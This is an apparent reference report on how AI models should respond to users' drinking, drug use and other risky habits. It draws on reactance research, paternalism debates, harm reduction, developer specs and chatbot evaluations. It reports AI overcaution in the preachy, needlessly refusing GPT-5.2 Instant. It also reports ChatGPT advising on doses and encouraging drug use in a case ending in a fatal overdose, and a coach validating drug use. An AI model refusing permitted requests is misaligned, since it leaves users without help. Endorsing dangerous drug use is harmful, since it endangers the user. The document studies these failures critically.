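Offering a real choice looks more promising. In one experiment, students felt less threatened when advised to wear protective clothing or use sunscreen than when advised to do only one of these. In another, people reacted better when they could pick from five ways of saving energy or water than when they were told to do all five. Both experiments measured how people felt about the message, not what they did afterwards. An assistant offers the same kind of choice when it asks, "Which two nights would be easiest?"

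Two other techniques have less evidence to support them. Warning people that they may find a message irritating reduced reactance in one study, but the same researchers could not repeat the result. Stressing the benefits of change instead of the harms of carrying on made no difference to reactance in the 2025 meta-analysis (a correlation of −0.02). On this evidence, "you might sleep better without it" and "it might be spoiling your sleep" carry the same risk of reactance.

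### Reversal

People can resist a message in conversation without acting on that resistance. In a reversal, they do more of what the message was meant to reduce. Telling people what is normal can cause a reversal. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each note gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face, which was happy if they used less than average and sad if they used more. The researchers then read the households' electricity meters.

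The table shows the change in daily use in kilowatt-hours. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Household | Note | First week | Three weeks after a second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Average only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | +0.24* | +0.10* |
| Above average | Average only | −1.22 | −1.03* |
| Above average | Average and sad face | −1.72 | −1.23 |

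Low users who saw only the average raised their use by nearly a tenth. Schultz and colleagues argue that people on both sides of an average move toward it because they don't want to be unusual, and that the happy face signaled to low users that being unusual was good.

Every household got feedback, so regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, since low users tend to drift up and high users down even without a note. But low users who got a happy face should have drifted up just as much as those who didn't, so comparing the two groups helps to check this. By my rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between them was 0.65 kWh in the first week, which could easily be chance, and 0.88 kWh later, which is just statistically significant. The reversal is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than you might expect for such a famous experiment.

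The same mistake is easy to make with alcohol. An assistant might mention, as a neutral fact, that the average drinker has ten units a week, but a user who has four would learn that they could have six more and still be average. Schultz and colleagues give the example of campus posters saying that most students have "four or fewer drinks" at a party, which makes not drinking look odd. The German trial of computer-written letters may have done so badly in part because light drinkers drank more after reading them, since the letters compared people's drinking with other people's and went to almost any drinker.

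The example user drinks far above the guideline, so a comparison with 14 units shouldn't lead them to drink more. But someone who drinks four units could read 14 as an allowance. If that user asks, the assistant can add the equivalent of the happy face: "You're well under it, and less is better for you."

Later trials of the energy notes suggest that reversal happens only in some people. In 2018, Schultz and colleagues reported that a company called Opower had turned the method into regular reports for more than 60 million households. Average savings were 2% to 5% in over 100 programmes, many of which had a randomised comparison group that got no reports. But a reanalysis found that energy use rose among politically conservative households that used more than average, gave nothing to environmental organisations and didn't pay for renewable energy. These households may not have cared about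 resembling the people they were compared with. A designer who looks only at the average saving can therefore miss a reversal in a minority of people.

The most cited warnings about backfiring come from public campaigns. The US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign spent years advertising against cannabis. Hornik and colleagues evaluated it in 2008 and found no sign that it had reduced use, and some sign that teenagers who saw more of the advertisements were later more likely to start. One proposed explanation is that constant advertisements about cannabis imply that everybody uses it.

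Some evidence on that campaign is more encouraging. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a systematic review, includes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which those who liked the advertisements later used less cannabis. The link held only among those who already used cannabis, and it may reflect that teenagers who are thinking of stopping like such advertisements more.

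One anti-smoking campaign showed a similar split between intentions and behaviour to the anti-binge messages. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) found that young Americans who remembered the tobacco industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements had stronger intentions to smoke soon, but were no more likely to start. Those who remembered the rival "truth" campaign had weaker intentions and were less likely to start. Neither result proves that the advertisements had an effect, because young people who are already curious about smoking may notice them differently.

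### Users who hide the habit or leave

If an assistant comments on a user's drinking when they mention wine, the user's easiest way to avoid another comment is to stop mentioning it. There are no good figures on how many users do this. It is also hard to detect, because the transcripts look the same whether the user has cut down or only stopped talking about it. A developer that counted fewer mentions of alcohol as success would therefore reward the comments that users most wanted to avoid. Hiding the drinking can also put the user at risk. If the example user later asks about sleeping tablets without mentioning the wine, the assistant won't know to warn them about taking the two together.

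Users can also leave, and the evidence for this comes from complaints. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) reported feedback that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI also conceded that the model's tone could seem overbearing and that it made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The new model was meant to cut unnecessary refusals, moralising preambles and phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model starts by explaining at length what it can't help with, while the new one asks for the arrow's weight and speed.

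9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported that such formulaic replies had become a source of memes. Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken* says the tone reportedly led some people to cancel their subscriptions, but this claim is second-hand and comes without numbers. The complaints were about tone and refusals in general, not remarks on drinking. They are still relevant because a model told by its designer to show concern might write something like "take a breath".

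A developer can't tell from complaints whether a comment was useless or merely unwelcome. Someone who dislikes hearing about their gambling may complain about a comment even if it is accurate. A company that loses customers over such comments has a commercial reason to remove them all, including any that help. The release note lists what users disliked but gives no figures on whether anyone was better or worse off.

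Unrequested helpline messages raise the same problem with more at stake. Ajmani and colleagues found that people in a crisis often turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma or being a burden, so a reply that sounds judgemental removes their reason for using it. They also cite evidence that few people use crisis lines when a service suggests them regardless of context.

Switching assistants can help a user, as it did when Allan Brooks took his theory to another chatbot. But Brooks was looking for a second opinion, and a user who leaves to avoid a warning will probably choose an assistant that doesn't give one.

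### Distress and shame

A comment can also hurt someone who accepts it. Reassurance is the clearest example. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling them "you're not broken", though the user hadn't said they were. Such reassurance assumes a worry and may introduce it, just as "you can beat this" tells a drinker that the assistant thinks they have a problem. OpenAI called the sentence unhelpful. The new model's reply drops it but still offers milder reassurance, saying that the trouble usually isn't that something is wrong with people and ending by saying it is not a personal failure.

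A comment that makes a user feel ashamed can seem to have worked. Suppose the example user answers the remark about wine with "I know, I'm disgusting, I need to stop". A system that counts change talk would score this as a good reply. The user may mean it, or may be punishing themselves and drink an hour later. Experiments on reactance would miss this because they measure whether a message made people angry, not whether it made them ashamed.

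A message can reduce reactance in a way that risks hurting the user. Reynolds-Tylus describes a study of leaflets for people with diabetes, in which those that asked what readers' children or friends were learning from their food choices caused less reactance than those about the readers' own health. In a chat, asking a drinker, unprompted, what their children are learning from their drinking could be cruel. A designer who tests wording only for reactance might choose that question anyway.

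People can also worry too much about causing distress. Studies have not found that asking about suicide increases suicidal thoughts, despite a long-standing fear that it might plant the idea. But these studies tested direct questions, so they don't show that every expression of concern is harmless.

### How common harm is

The alcohol trials should be the best source on how often these things happen, but only five of the 69 that Kaner and colleagues reviewed reported on adverse effects. In two of those, nobody had any. Two others looked at problems with driving and found them equally common with and without the conversation. The fifth found that the intervention increased binge drinking among women. Kaner and colleagues rated this evidence as very low quality. One trial in five is not a usable estimate of how often harm occurs, and the other 64 trials aren't evidence that the conversation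 was safe, because they didn't report on adverse effects.

The main results are somewhat reassuring. In 82% of the trials that measured weekly drinking, people who had the conversation drank less than the comparison group, and with such a small average effect, some of the other trials would show the opposite by chance. But some people can get worse even when the average improves. If one person in ten drank 50 g of alcohol a week more after the conversation and the other nine drank 28 g less, average drinking would still fall by about 20 g a week.

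A trial's ordinary results can also show harm that no one calls an adverse effect. For example, emergency patients who got the web-based referral program had a lower rate of attempts to quit.

However, several well-known fears about backfiring have turned out to be exaggerated. Health messages that use fear generally shift people in the intended direction, and researchers have not found conditions in which they reliably backfire. In political science, an early finding that corrections made people believe a falsehood more strongly mostly did not replicate in larger experiments. *Unintended consequences of negative messages*, a thesis on alcohol messages, tested whether heavy drinkers with high self-esteem would intend to drink more after a negative message. Its second study, with 490 students, did not replicate the first, and if anything, those drinkers intended to drink less.

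Mild resistance is therefore likely to be common and usually short-lived, while reversal is probably uncommon and limited to certain people or messages, such as averages given to light users. Nobody can say how often a comment leads to hiding, leaving or shame. A designer should weigh that uncertainty against the benefit, which is also small. If a comment reached a million people and left even 1% of them ashamed or more secretive, that would be 10,000 people.

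### Warning signs and repairs

The best support for any repair comes from psychotherapy. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients, who tend to resist being told what to do, did considerably better when therapists were less directive (d = 0.79). Those patients had chosen therapy and saw a human therapist, so the effect size doesn't apply to a chat, but the finding supports backing off when a user bristles. The other repairs in the table are based on judgement. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so the assistant should change what it does without telling users what it thinks they are feeling.

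| Sign in the transcript | Possible harm | Innocent explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone I know drinks that", or "I didn't ask for a lecture" | Resistance | The comment was beside the point | Concede in a few words, answer the original request and drop the subject. |
| The argument lasts several turns and the assistant's replies get longer | Resistance that the assistant is feeding | The user enjoys debating | Stop giving reasons. Say the decision is theirs and ask what they need help with. |
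| "So I'm below average? I can have another, then" | Reversal | A joke | Drop the average and say that less is better for health. |
| The user reports drinking more since the comment | Reversal | A bad week, or a more honest count | Don't repeat the comment. Ask what has changed, and check for signs of dependence. |
| "Forget I said that", or the wine vanishes from later questions about sleep | Hiding | The user is drinking less | Don't probe. When a question involves medicines, include the warning about alcohol that anyone would get. |
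| "Just answer, no warnings", or talk of switching to another assistant | Leaving | A taste for short replies | Do as the user asks, except where there is immediate danger. |
| "I'm perfectly calm. Why are you telling me to breathe?" | Distress from a wrong guess about feelings | Mild amusement | Say "I misread that" and go back to the task, without further reassurance. |
| "Sorry, I know, I'm pathetic" | Shame | A figure of speech, or a real wish to change | Don't agree, praise or offer a plan yet. Say "That's a harsh thing to call yourself" and let the user reply. If they sound hopeless, ask about suicide. |

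## Paternalism and the user's right to decide

Even if a developer avoided all these harms, and a sentence about wine reliably led people to drink less, some users would still say that their drinking is none of the assistant's business. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) separates two arguments against interfering with people for their own good. The practical argument is that allowing such interference tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that people have a right to run their own lives, which interference violates even when it turns out well. Better trial results would weaken only the practical argument, so they wouldn't answer these users' objection.

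### What counts as paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit that person. An unrequested remark about wine meets the conditions about consent and benefit, but it is doubtful that it interferes with the user's liberty or autonomy. The entry's clear cases of interference are threats of force, lying, imposing conditions, and withholding information that the person has a right to have. One true sentence at the end of an answer is none of these. If a user asks why they wake at 3 a.m., an assistant that doesn't mention the wine, to spare their feelings, is closer to paternalism than one that does, because it withholds relevant information.

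Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of soft paternalism applies well to conversations. When someone's choice isn't fully voluntary, others may give them information or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes.

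It also matters whether a choice is a mistake by the person's own values or only by somebody else's, a question Ben-Moshe raises in *Internal and External Paternalism*. The example user wants to sleep through the night, and the wine may be preventing it, so the assistant can mention the wine to serve the user's own goal. If the user prefers the wine to the sleep, an assistant that kept pressing would be imposing its own goal.

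The table applies the distinction to four things an assistant might do, for the example user and for an experienced climber planning a solo winter route.

| Act | The nightly half bottle | The climber | Soft or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | "Have you noticed a difference on a night without it?" | "Have you seen today's avalanche forecast?" | Soft at most, since it checks what the person knows |
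| Informing | Alcohol makes sleep lighter later in the night | The forecast gives a high risk on that slope | Soft at most, if the fact is true and relevant |
| Persuading | Arguing for two nights off | Arguing for an easier route | Acceptable on request, but closer to hard if the assistant repeats it or picks only the facts that help its case |
| Refusing help | No email about the missed morning until the user discusses the wine | No route plan | Hard, if the only reason is the user's own good |

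A developer might argue that refusing help interferes with nobody, because users have no right to a route plan. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar puzzle, in which a father leaves one child's share of his money with a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the child has lost. But an assistant that normally writes emails clearly imposes a condition if it withholds one until the user talks about drinking. Refusal is easier to defend when someone else is in danger, as when a user who has been drinking wants directions to collect a child from school. Refusing in that case isn't paternalism, because it protects the child.

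The climber already knows that climbing alone in winter is dangerous, so the assistant doesn't need to say it. The avalanche forecast is worth mentioning because it changes daily and even an expert can miss it. The same test, whether the person might not know something useful, applies to someone who uses cannabis a few times a year in a place where it is legal. If they ask for a film to watch afterwards, the assistant should recommend a film. If they mention that it's their first time eating cannabis instead of smoking it, it's worth adding that edibles can take two hours to work, so people often take more too soon.

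Drinking is a harder case than climbing because dependence impairs control, so a dependent drinker's choice may not be fully voluntary. But a user who says "I know it's a lot, and I enjoy it" has given no sign of impaired control. If the assistant treated that answer as a symptom, drinkers would have no way to decline the conversation.

### Arguments for speaking

A caring friend who heard about the wine and the bad nights would probably mention the connection. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this kind of relationship. It argues that people trust mentors, coaches and therapists for their willingness to say unwelcome things, and that assistants trained to please their users haven't earned that trust.

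The comparison is a good reason to be honest but a weaker reason to volunteer opinions, because people choose their therapists and a friend has years of knowledge to draw on. Anderson and colleagues also mention a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy, which is a poor model for dealing with adults. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. For the climber, a fellow climber who asks about the forecast is more useful than a friend who only expresses worry by saying "be careful" before every trip.

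Silence can also make the assistant complicit. If it recommends magnesium and leaves out the wine, its answer is misleading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The email is different because excusing one missed morning does little to keep the drinking going, and the assistant doesn't know that wine was the cause. If the user asked for a similar email every Monday and blamed the wine, silence would be much harder to defend. Planning the climber's route contributes directly to the risk, but helping someone do what they have knowingly chosen isn't complicity in a wrong.

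Finally, the user may welcome the remark. One philosophical defence of paternalism is that it is justified when everyone would agree to it in advance, given suitable knowledge and motivation. This is a guess, but many people would plausibly agree to hear one relevant fact about their sleep, and far fewer would agree to regular comments on their drinking.

### Arguments for holding back

The user asked about magnesium, not about their drinking. That is a reason to object to a general remark about alcohol, but not to the fact about sleep, which helps answer the question.

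The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for this person. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, lists the "best judge" argument among the four strongest objections to it. This argument holds that outsiders are too distant from a person's life to judge it well. An assistant that has read three messages doesn't know whether the half bottle replaced something worse, or whether the user has already discussed it with a doctor. It knows even less about the climber's reasons for climbing. That is another reason to prefer a question or a "might" to a recommendation.

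A third objection is that a company that builds strict views on alcohol into an assistant influences millions of people, far more than a friend with the same views would. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec on some of the points where they disagreed. That is better than asking nobody, but broad agreement with a long document doesn't show that a particular user wants an assistant to bring up their drinking.

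Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the case for "nudges", would answer that influence is unavoidable. Any way of presenting choices makes some of them more likely, so a policy of silence also affects millions of people. Silence does have consequences, but a developer can still limit how far it spreads its own values by keeping the assistant to facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as the effect of alcohol on sleep. A weekly drinking guideline involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so the assistant should say whose guideline it is.

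The last objection is that people speak less freely when they think someone is tracking them. TalkingDrugs' *Dealing With Surveillance in Harm Reduction AI Tools* describes growing interest in using AI to predict drug-related risks in large populations, so that services can intervene early. To someone whose drug use is illegal, early detection could look much like policing. An occasional drug user may also lose a job over a record of their plans, while the climber has little to fear from one.

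These arguments are compatible with the brief opening suggested for the example user, but they don't support unrequested persuasion in any of the three cases.

### Helping people be safer without asking them to stop

Harm reduction is the position that people who take a risk deserve help to take it more safely, whether or not they intend to stop. Needle exchanges are the best-known example. Another is the British advice that dependent drinkers should keep their drinking steady until they can get medical help. If the example user asks what would help but doesn't want to drink less, the assistant could suggest finishing the wine earlier in the evening.

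The position has a moral side as well as a practical one. It treats the choice as the person's own and doesn't make help conditional on a promise to change. It also reaches people who avoid services because they expect a lecture.

Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes how an assistant failed one such person in two opposite ways. In November 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug, would get him high, saying he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. He kept using it over the next 18 months, for homework and computer problems as well as drugs. According to chat logs his mother gave the news site SFGate, ChatGPT went from refusing to advising him on doses, and then to openly encouraging him. In May 2025, he told his mother about his drug use and went to a clinic, where they agreed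 on a plan. She found him dead the next day from an overdose of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a combination he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier.

Supporters and opponents of harm reduction can both cite this case. The first refusal left a frightened teenager without the safety information he wanted, such as which drugs are deadly together. The later replies show how easily a system meant to be accepting can end up promoting drug use. Harm reduction requires an assistant to warn users just as plainly that a drug combination can kill, however many conversations they have had with it.

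Errors are a more basic problem. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health told Filter about a 2024 study that put questions from online recovery forums to AI models. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and high quality, but some endorsed detoxing at home in cases that needed medical supervision, or gave the wrong helpline. Lana Durjava, of an international network of people who use drugs, wants humans to vet such advice and people who use drugs to be involved at every stage from design to evaluation.

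Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, is an attempt at a safer design. It doesn't discuss buying or making drugs and doesn't independently give medical advice on detox. It directs people to human help if they mention signs of overdose risk, a wound or injecting for the first time. Its developers opened it to professionals before the public, and added a tool for finding local services because users asked for one. Filter reports no results on whether it makes anyone safer. A general assistant can't be this narrow, but it can direct people to human help in the same situations.

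One example in OpenAI's Model Spec only partly takes a harm reduction approach. A user asks whether it's bad that they use fentanyl twice a week. The approved reply explains the danger without condemning the user, and suggests treatment, support and "safer alternatives". It doesn't mention carrying naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, or having someone else present when they use. A harm reduction worker would bring these up first, and the user needs this advice now, whatever they decide about treatment.

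### Is motivational interviewing covert steering?

Motivational interviewing (MI) leads people to make the case for change themselves, so they may feel that the idea was entirely their own. They may never notice that the counsellor was using questions to push them in one direction, and so may not push back as they could against an open argument. On this view, MI is a more polite form of manipulation than confrontation, and possibly a more effective one.

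Miller and Rollnick reply that MI can't trick people into doing what they don't want, because it only draws out motives they already have. They also make compassion part of the method, meaning the counsellor works for the client's benefit. They warn against steering a client towards an outcome in which the counsellor has a personal stake.

The first part of the reply isn't enough, since a good salesperson also draws on motives that customers already have. The reply therefore depends mostly on compassion and the absence of a personal stake, which are both difficult to establish when the counsellor is a company's product. Several groups decide an assistant's goals, including those who write its instructions and those who set its commercial targets, and a user can't question any of them. The company gains nothing when the example user drinks less, and may lose a customer who feels nagged. If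 the problem is compulsive use of the assistant, the company's interest is directly opposed to the user's.

One test of a technique is whether it would still work if the assistant explained it. Some nudges fail, as when road engineers paint lane lines closer together before a bend so that drivers think they are going faster than they are. The question about nights without wine passes easily, because it still works if the assistant adds, "I'm asking because the wine may be what's waking you." Choosing which half of the user's sentence to reflect, in the hope that they will talk themselves into drinking less, probably fails. Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

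OpenAI's rules are also hard to reconcile with full MI. They forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they give selective emphasis as an example of steering. Asking only for reasons to change is selective emphasis, unless the user has said they want to change. An assistant should therefore use the directional parts of MI only after the user has asked for help with drinking less. Waiting for that request loses little, because the evidence for pursuing change talk is weak. The objection doesn't apply to listening and asking permission.

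### Consent, opt-in modes and an off switch

Consent would remove much of the difficulty, because an intervention that someone has agreed to isn't paternalism by the encyclopedia's definition. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly give its reasons, based on the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

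In coach mode, the assistant might tell the example user, "You said you wanted to sleep better, and this is the fourth bad night you've mentioned after wine. Do you want to look at that?" In concierge mode, it would only write the email. The climber could choose coach mode for training and concierge mode for route plans.

Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because the default setting, the names of the modes ("coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge") and the layout of the menu also steer people. The coach would also watch for patterns like worsening sleep or growing dependence on the assistant, so a user who turns it on is agreeing to monitoring and should know that before choosing. The proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has tested whether such a mode improves people's lives. The paper cites a study in which people readily followed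 personal advice from AI but their well-being didn't improve.

The opt-in proposal also misses the people brief interventions are meant for, because hazardous drinkers who see no problem with their drinking won't turn on a coaching feature. Opt-in is the right rule for sustained interventions, such as follow-ups or repeated challenges. But requiring it for a single relevant fact would force the assistant to give the example user an incomplete answer about sleep.

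An opt-out suits that single remark better. A user should be able to say "don't comment on my habits" once and have it apply in every later conversation. The setting should be general, because a stored instruction such as "no comments about alcohol" would suggest a drinking problem to anyone who saw it. It should stop remarks about how the user lives, but not warnings about immediate danger or about mixing alcohol with a medicine the user asks about. Few people look through settings menus, so the assistant should also accept the instruction in ordinary conversation.

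Gambling makes it harder to decide whether an assistant should let users turn off reminders immediately. Someone who asks for reminders on Sunday morning may cancel them at 2 a.m. on Monday, during a losing streak, and it is unclear which decision the assistant should respect. One argument in the encyclopedia entry is that restricting people's freedom for a short time can protect it in the long run. British gambling sites apply this idea when they make customers wait before a higher deposit limit takes effect. An assistant could similarly wait before turning off reminders, provided that the user chose this delay beforehand.

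### What developers' rules say

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by authority. No instruction can override root rules, but contrary instructions or even context can override guidelines. The rule that best fits the wine case is a guideline called "Highlight possible misalignments". Under it, the assistant should usually just help with the task. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. It must never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

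This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, but it leaves the model with the hard task of deciding what the user's long-term goals are. By default, the model should assume that they include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. Health isn't on the list, so drinking less would have to count as self-improvement, and the climber might count the climb as self-improvement too.

The Spec's examples also support different answers. In one, a user walks away from a lit stove during a video call. The assistant should say nothing until black smoke rises from the pan, and an earlier warning counts as a violation. In another, a user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter. The approved reply reminds the user that they have been saving for a home and suggests some alternatives first, without supplying the letter. Simply writing the letter counts as a violation. The assistant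 would write the email about the missed morning without comment if it followed the stove example, but would raise the drinking before writing anything if it followed the resignation example. The stove example is about imminent danger and the other about long-term goals, which explains part of the difference. The resignation example is still hard to reconcile with respect for the user's decision, because the assistant could write the letter and put the concern below it, which would tell the user just as much and withhold nothing.

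These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers and factual accuracy, along with small edits. The rules for ages 13 to 17 call for intervening earlier and encouraging the involvement of parents or other trusted adults, which matches Mill's different burden of proof for children.

Anthropic's constitution relies more openly on judgement. It describes enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they support opposite responses when a user mentions drinking wine every night, and Claude has to find the balance. The guidance is more definite for the climber. When a legal activity endangers only the person doing it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The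 constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk.

Both companies therefore allow an assistant to express concern briefly but not to lecture. Neither specifies how many times an assistant may raise the same habit, or how strong the evidence must be before it raises the habit at all. A developer who wants consistent behaviour has to add those rules.

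### The commercial interest in saying nothing

OpenAI's root rules forbid the assistant to pursue revenue for the company. In the Spec's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should tell them that the free plan may be enough. But a model can come to serve a commercial interest without having revenue as a goal, as Anderson and colleagues describe. During training, people choose between two candidate replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the one they chose. If raters, who never find out how the user slept, slightly prefer the answer about magnesium that doesn't mention wine, the model learns to leave the wine out. Companies that charge by usage or aim to retain customers have little reason to correct this, particularly when the healthier outcome is that someone uses the product less.

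Businesses that build on these models can also benefit when the assistant says nothing. The rule about long-term goals is only a guideline, so it would not stop a betting company from instructing its assistant not to mention a customer's losses, though the root rules on self-harm and imminent danger would still apply. OpenAI justifies giving developers broad latitude partly by trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. But competition does little to protect a gambler, who may prefer the app that never mentions the losses.

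Anderson and colleagues ask providers to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update to see whether the model has become more likely to agree with users.

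## Testing whether a model does this well and whether it helps

Repeating a test after every update is useful only if the test measures something that matters. Developers need to know whether the model can hold this kind of conversation and whether the conversation changes what people do afterwards. Researchers have learned a fair amount about the first question but very little about the second.

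### Can a model hold the conversation?

The usual yardstick for counsellors is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) scale. A trained coder goes through a session and gives two scores from 1 to 5. The technical score is for drawing out change talk and not feeding sustain talk, and the relational score is for empathy and partnership. The coder also counts behaviours such as questions, persuasion and reflections. A simple reflection restates what the person said, and a complex one adds something they implied. These are the thresholds that Jha and colleagues used in their benchmark:

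| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

Ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, wrote the counsellor's lines in 96 sessions reconstructed from training videos and remembered cases. Eight of the ten were at least fair on all four measures. The best three then did the same for 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in India. Gemini ranked first in 26 of these, and the psychiatrist who had held the sessions ranked first in 7. Two other psychiatrists tried to tell human from AI in the reconstructed sessions and were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by answering "AI" every time.

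Part of this success comes from how the MITI scores replies. Nearly all of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. A plain "yeah" gets no credit, though Jha and colleagues concede that it can be the more helpful reply. A bigger limitation is that the patients' lines were fixed. Each model replied to lines the patient had said to someone else, and it never saw its own earlier replies. The test therefore couldn't show how a patient would react to a clumsy reply or whether the model would drift over a conversation.

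Researchers at Flinders University in Australia found that GPT-4o drifted during 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. mivision's *AI Not Ready to Coach Health Future* (2025) reports that the model started well, using complex reflections and affirmations and avoiding confrontation. Later it gave long stretches of advice and bulleted to-do lists, and tried to end conversations early. Jha and colleagues quote the model's scores as 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for relationship, both below fair. They suggest that the Flinders team's simpler prompt may explain the gap, but the model and the length of the conversations also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

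One possible remedy is to split the job into steps. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Mair, 2026) describes a chatbot built on Llama 3.3 in which one step identifies the stage of the conversation, another plans the reply and a third writes it. Eighteen adults discussed exercise with this chatbot, a newly trained human coach and a scripted bot. The chatbot made 0.84 reflections per question, the coach 0.62 and the scripted bot 0.25, all below the MITI's threshold for "fair". The participants were pretending to be inactive, and two thirds of them met the guidelines for exercise. Change talk made up 91% of what they said for or against change with the chatbot, but because they were playing a role, saying it committed them to nothing. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, which may be too short for drift to appear.

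Two studies used people who actually had the habit. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with 106 smokers, who talked to it for a median of 19 minutes. Clinicians had helped revise its instructions over many rounds because early versions talked too much, assumed things about the person's smoking and moved to planning too soon. In the final version, 98% of the chatbot's statements were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. GPT-4o also classified the statements, but it agreed reasonably well with four human coders on ten transcripts. The smokers gave the chatbot an average of 42 out of 50 for empathy, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study.

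The other study comes closest to the example user. Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* describes a 2025 pilot by Suffoletto and colleagues, in which 45 people aged 18 to 25 talked about their drinking with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They drank at least ten standard drinks a week, and their average AUDIT score was 7.6, just under the British threshold for a brief intervention. After the first eight people, the researchers revised the chatbot. The other 37 rated its MI skills at 81 to 83 out of 100, slightly above the target of 80, though some found it formulaic. The researchers found no unsafe replies in the transcripts, but finding none in 45 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

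Nearly all of these participants had agreed to talk to a counsellor about a habit, or were acting. The studies therefore apply to conversations in which the user has already accepted an offer to talk. They did not test whether a model can mention wine in an answer about magnesium, or drop the subject when the user ignores it.

### When warmth makes a model less safe

A model can score well on empathy and still say something harmful. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a coach for people at risk from drug use and HIV. Six staff and 28 clients of a community organisation in Los Angeles each chose a habit they had struggled with, then added remarks to the conversation that were designed to provoke a mistake.

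Glow's first component asks what led up to an episode of drug use, and its second then suggests coping skills. The first handled 8 of 18 risky remarks appropriately, and the second handled 19 of 21. (The remarks add up to 39, although the paper reports 37 probes.) When a tester wrote that smoking all day kept them functioning, the first component replied that this "makes total sense". Wang and colleagues call this the "empathy trap", in which the coach validates the drug use when it should validate only the distress behind it.

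They think the second component did better because it could see the person's own account of the harm. When one tester asked why they shouldn't carry on, the component reminded them that they had described feeling worse once the numbness wore off. This explanation is plausible, but the two components also had different jobs and instructions. In addition, only one researcher judged the replies, under a clinician's supervision but without standard criteria.

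A model following the design in this reference could easily slip from describing what a risky habit does for the user to calling the habit a good idea. If the example user says that wine is the only thing that switches their brain off, the suggested reply is "It does a job for you after work." That describes what the wine does without endorsing it. Testers should look in particular for replies that endorse the drinking.

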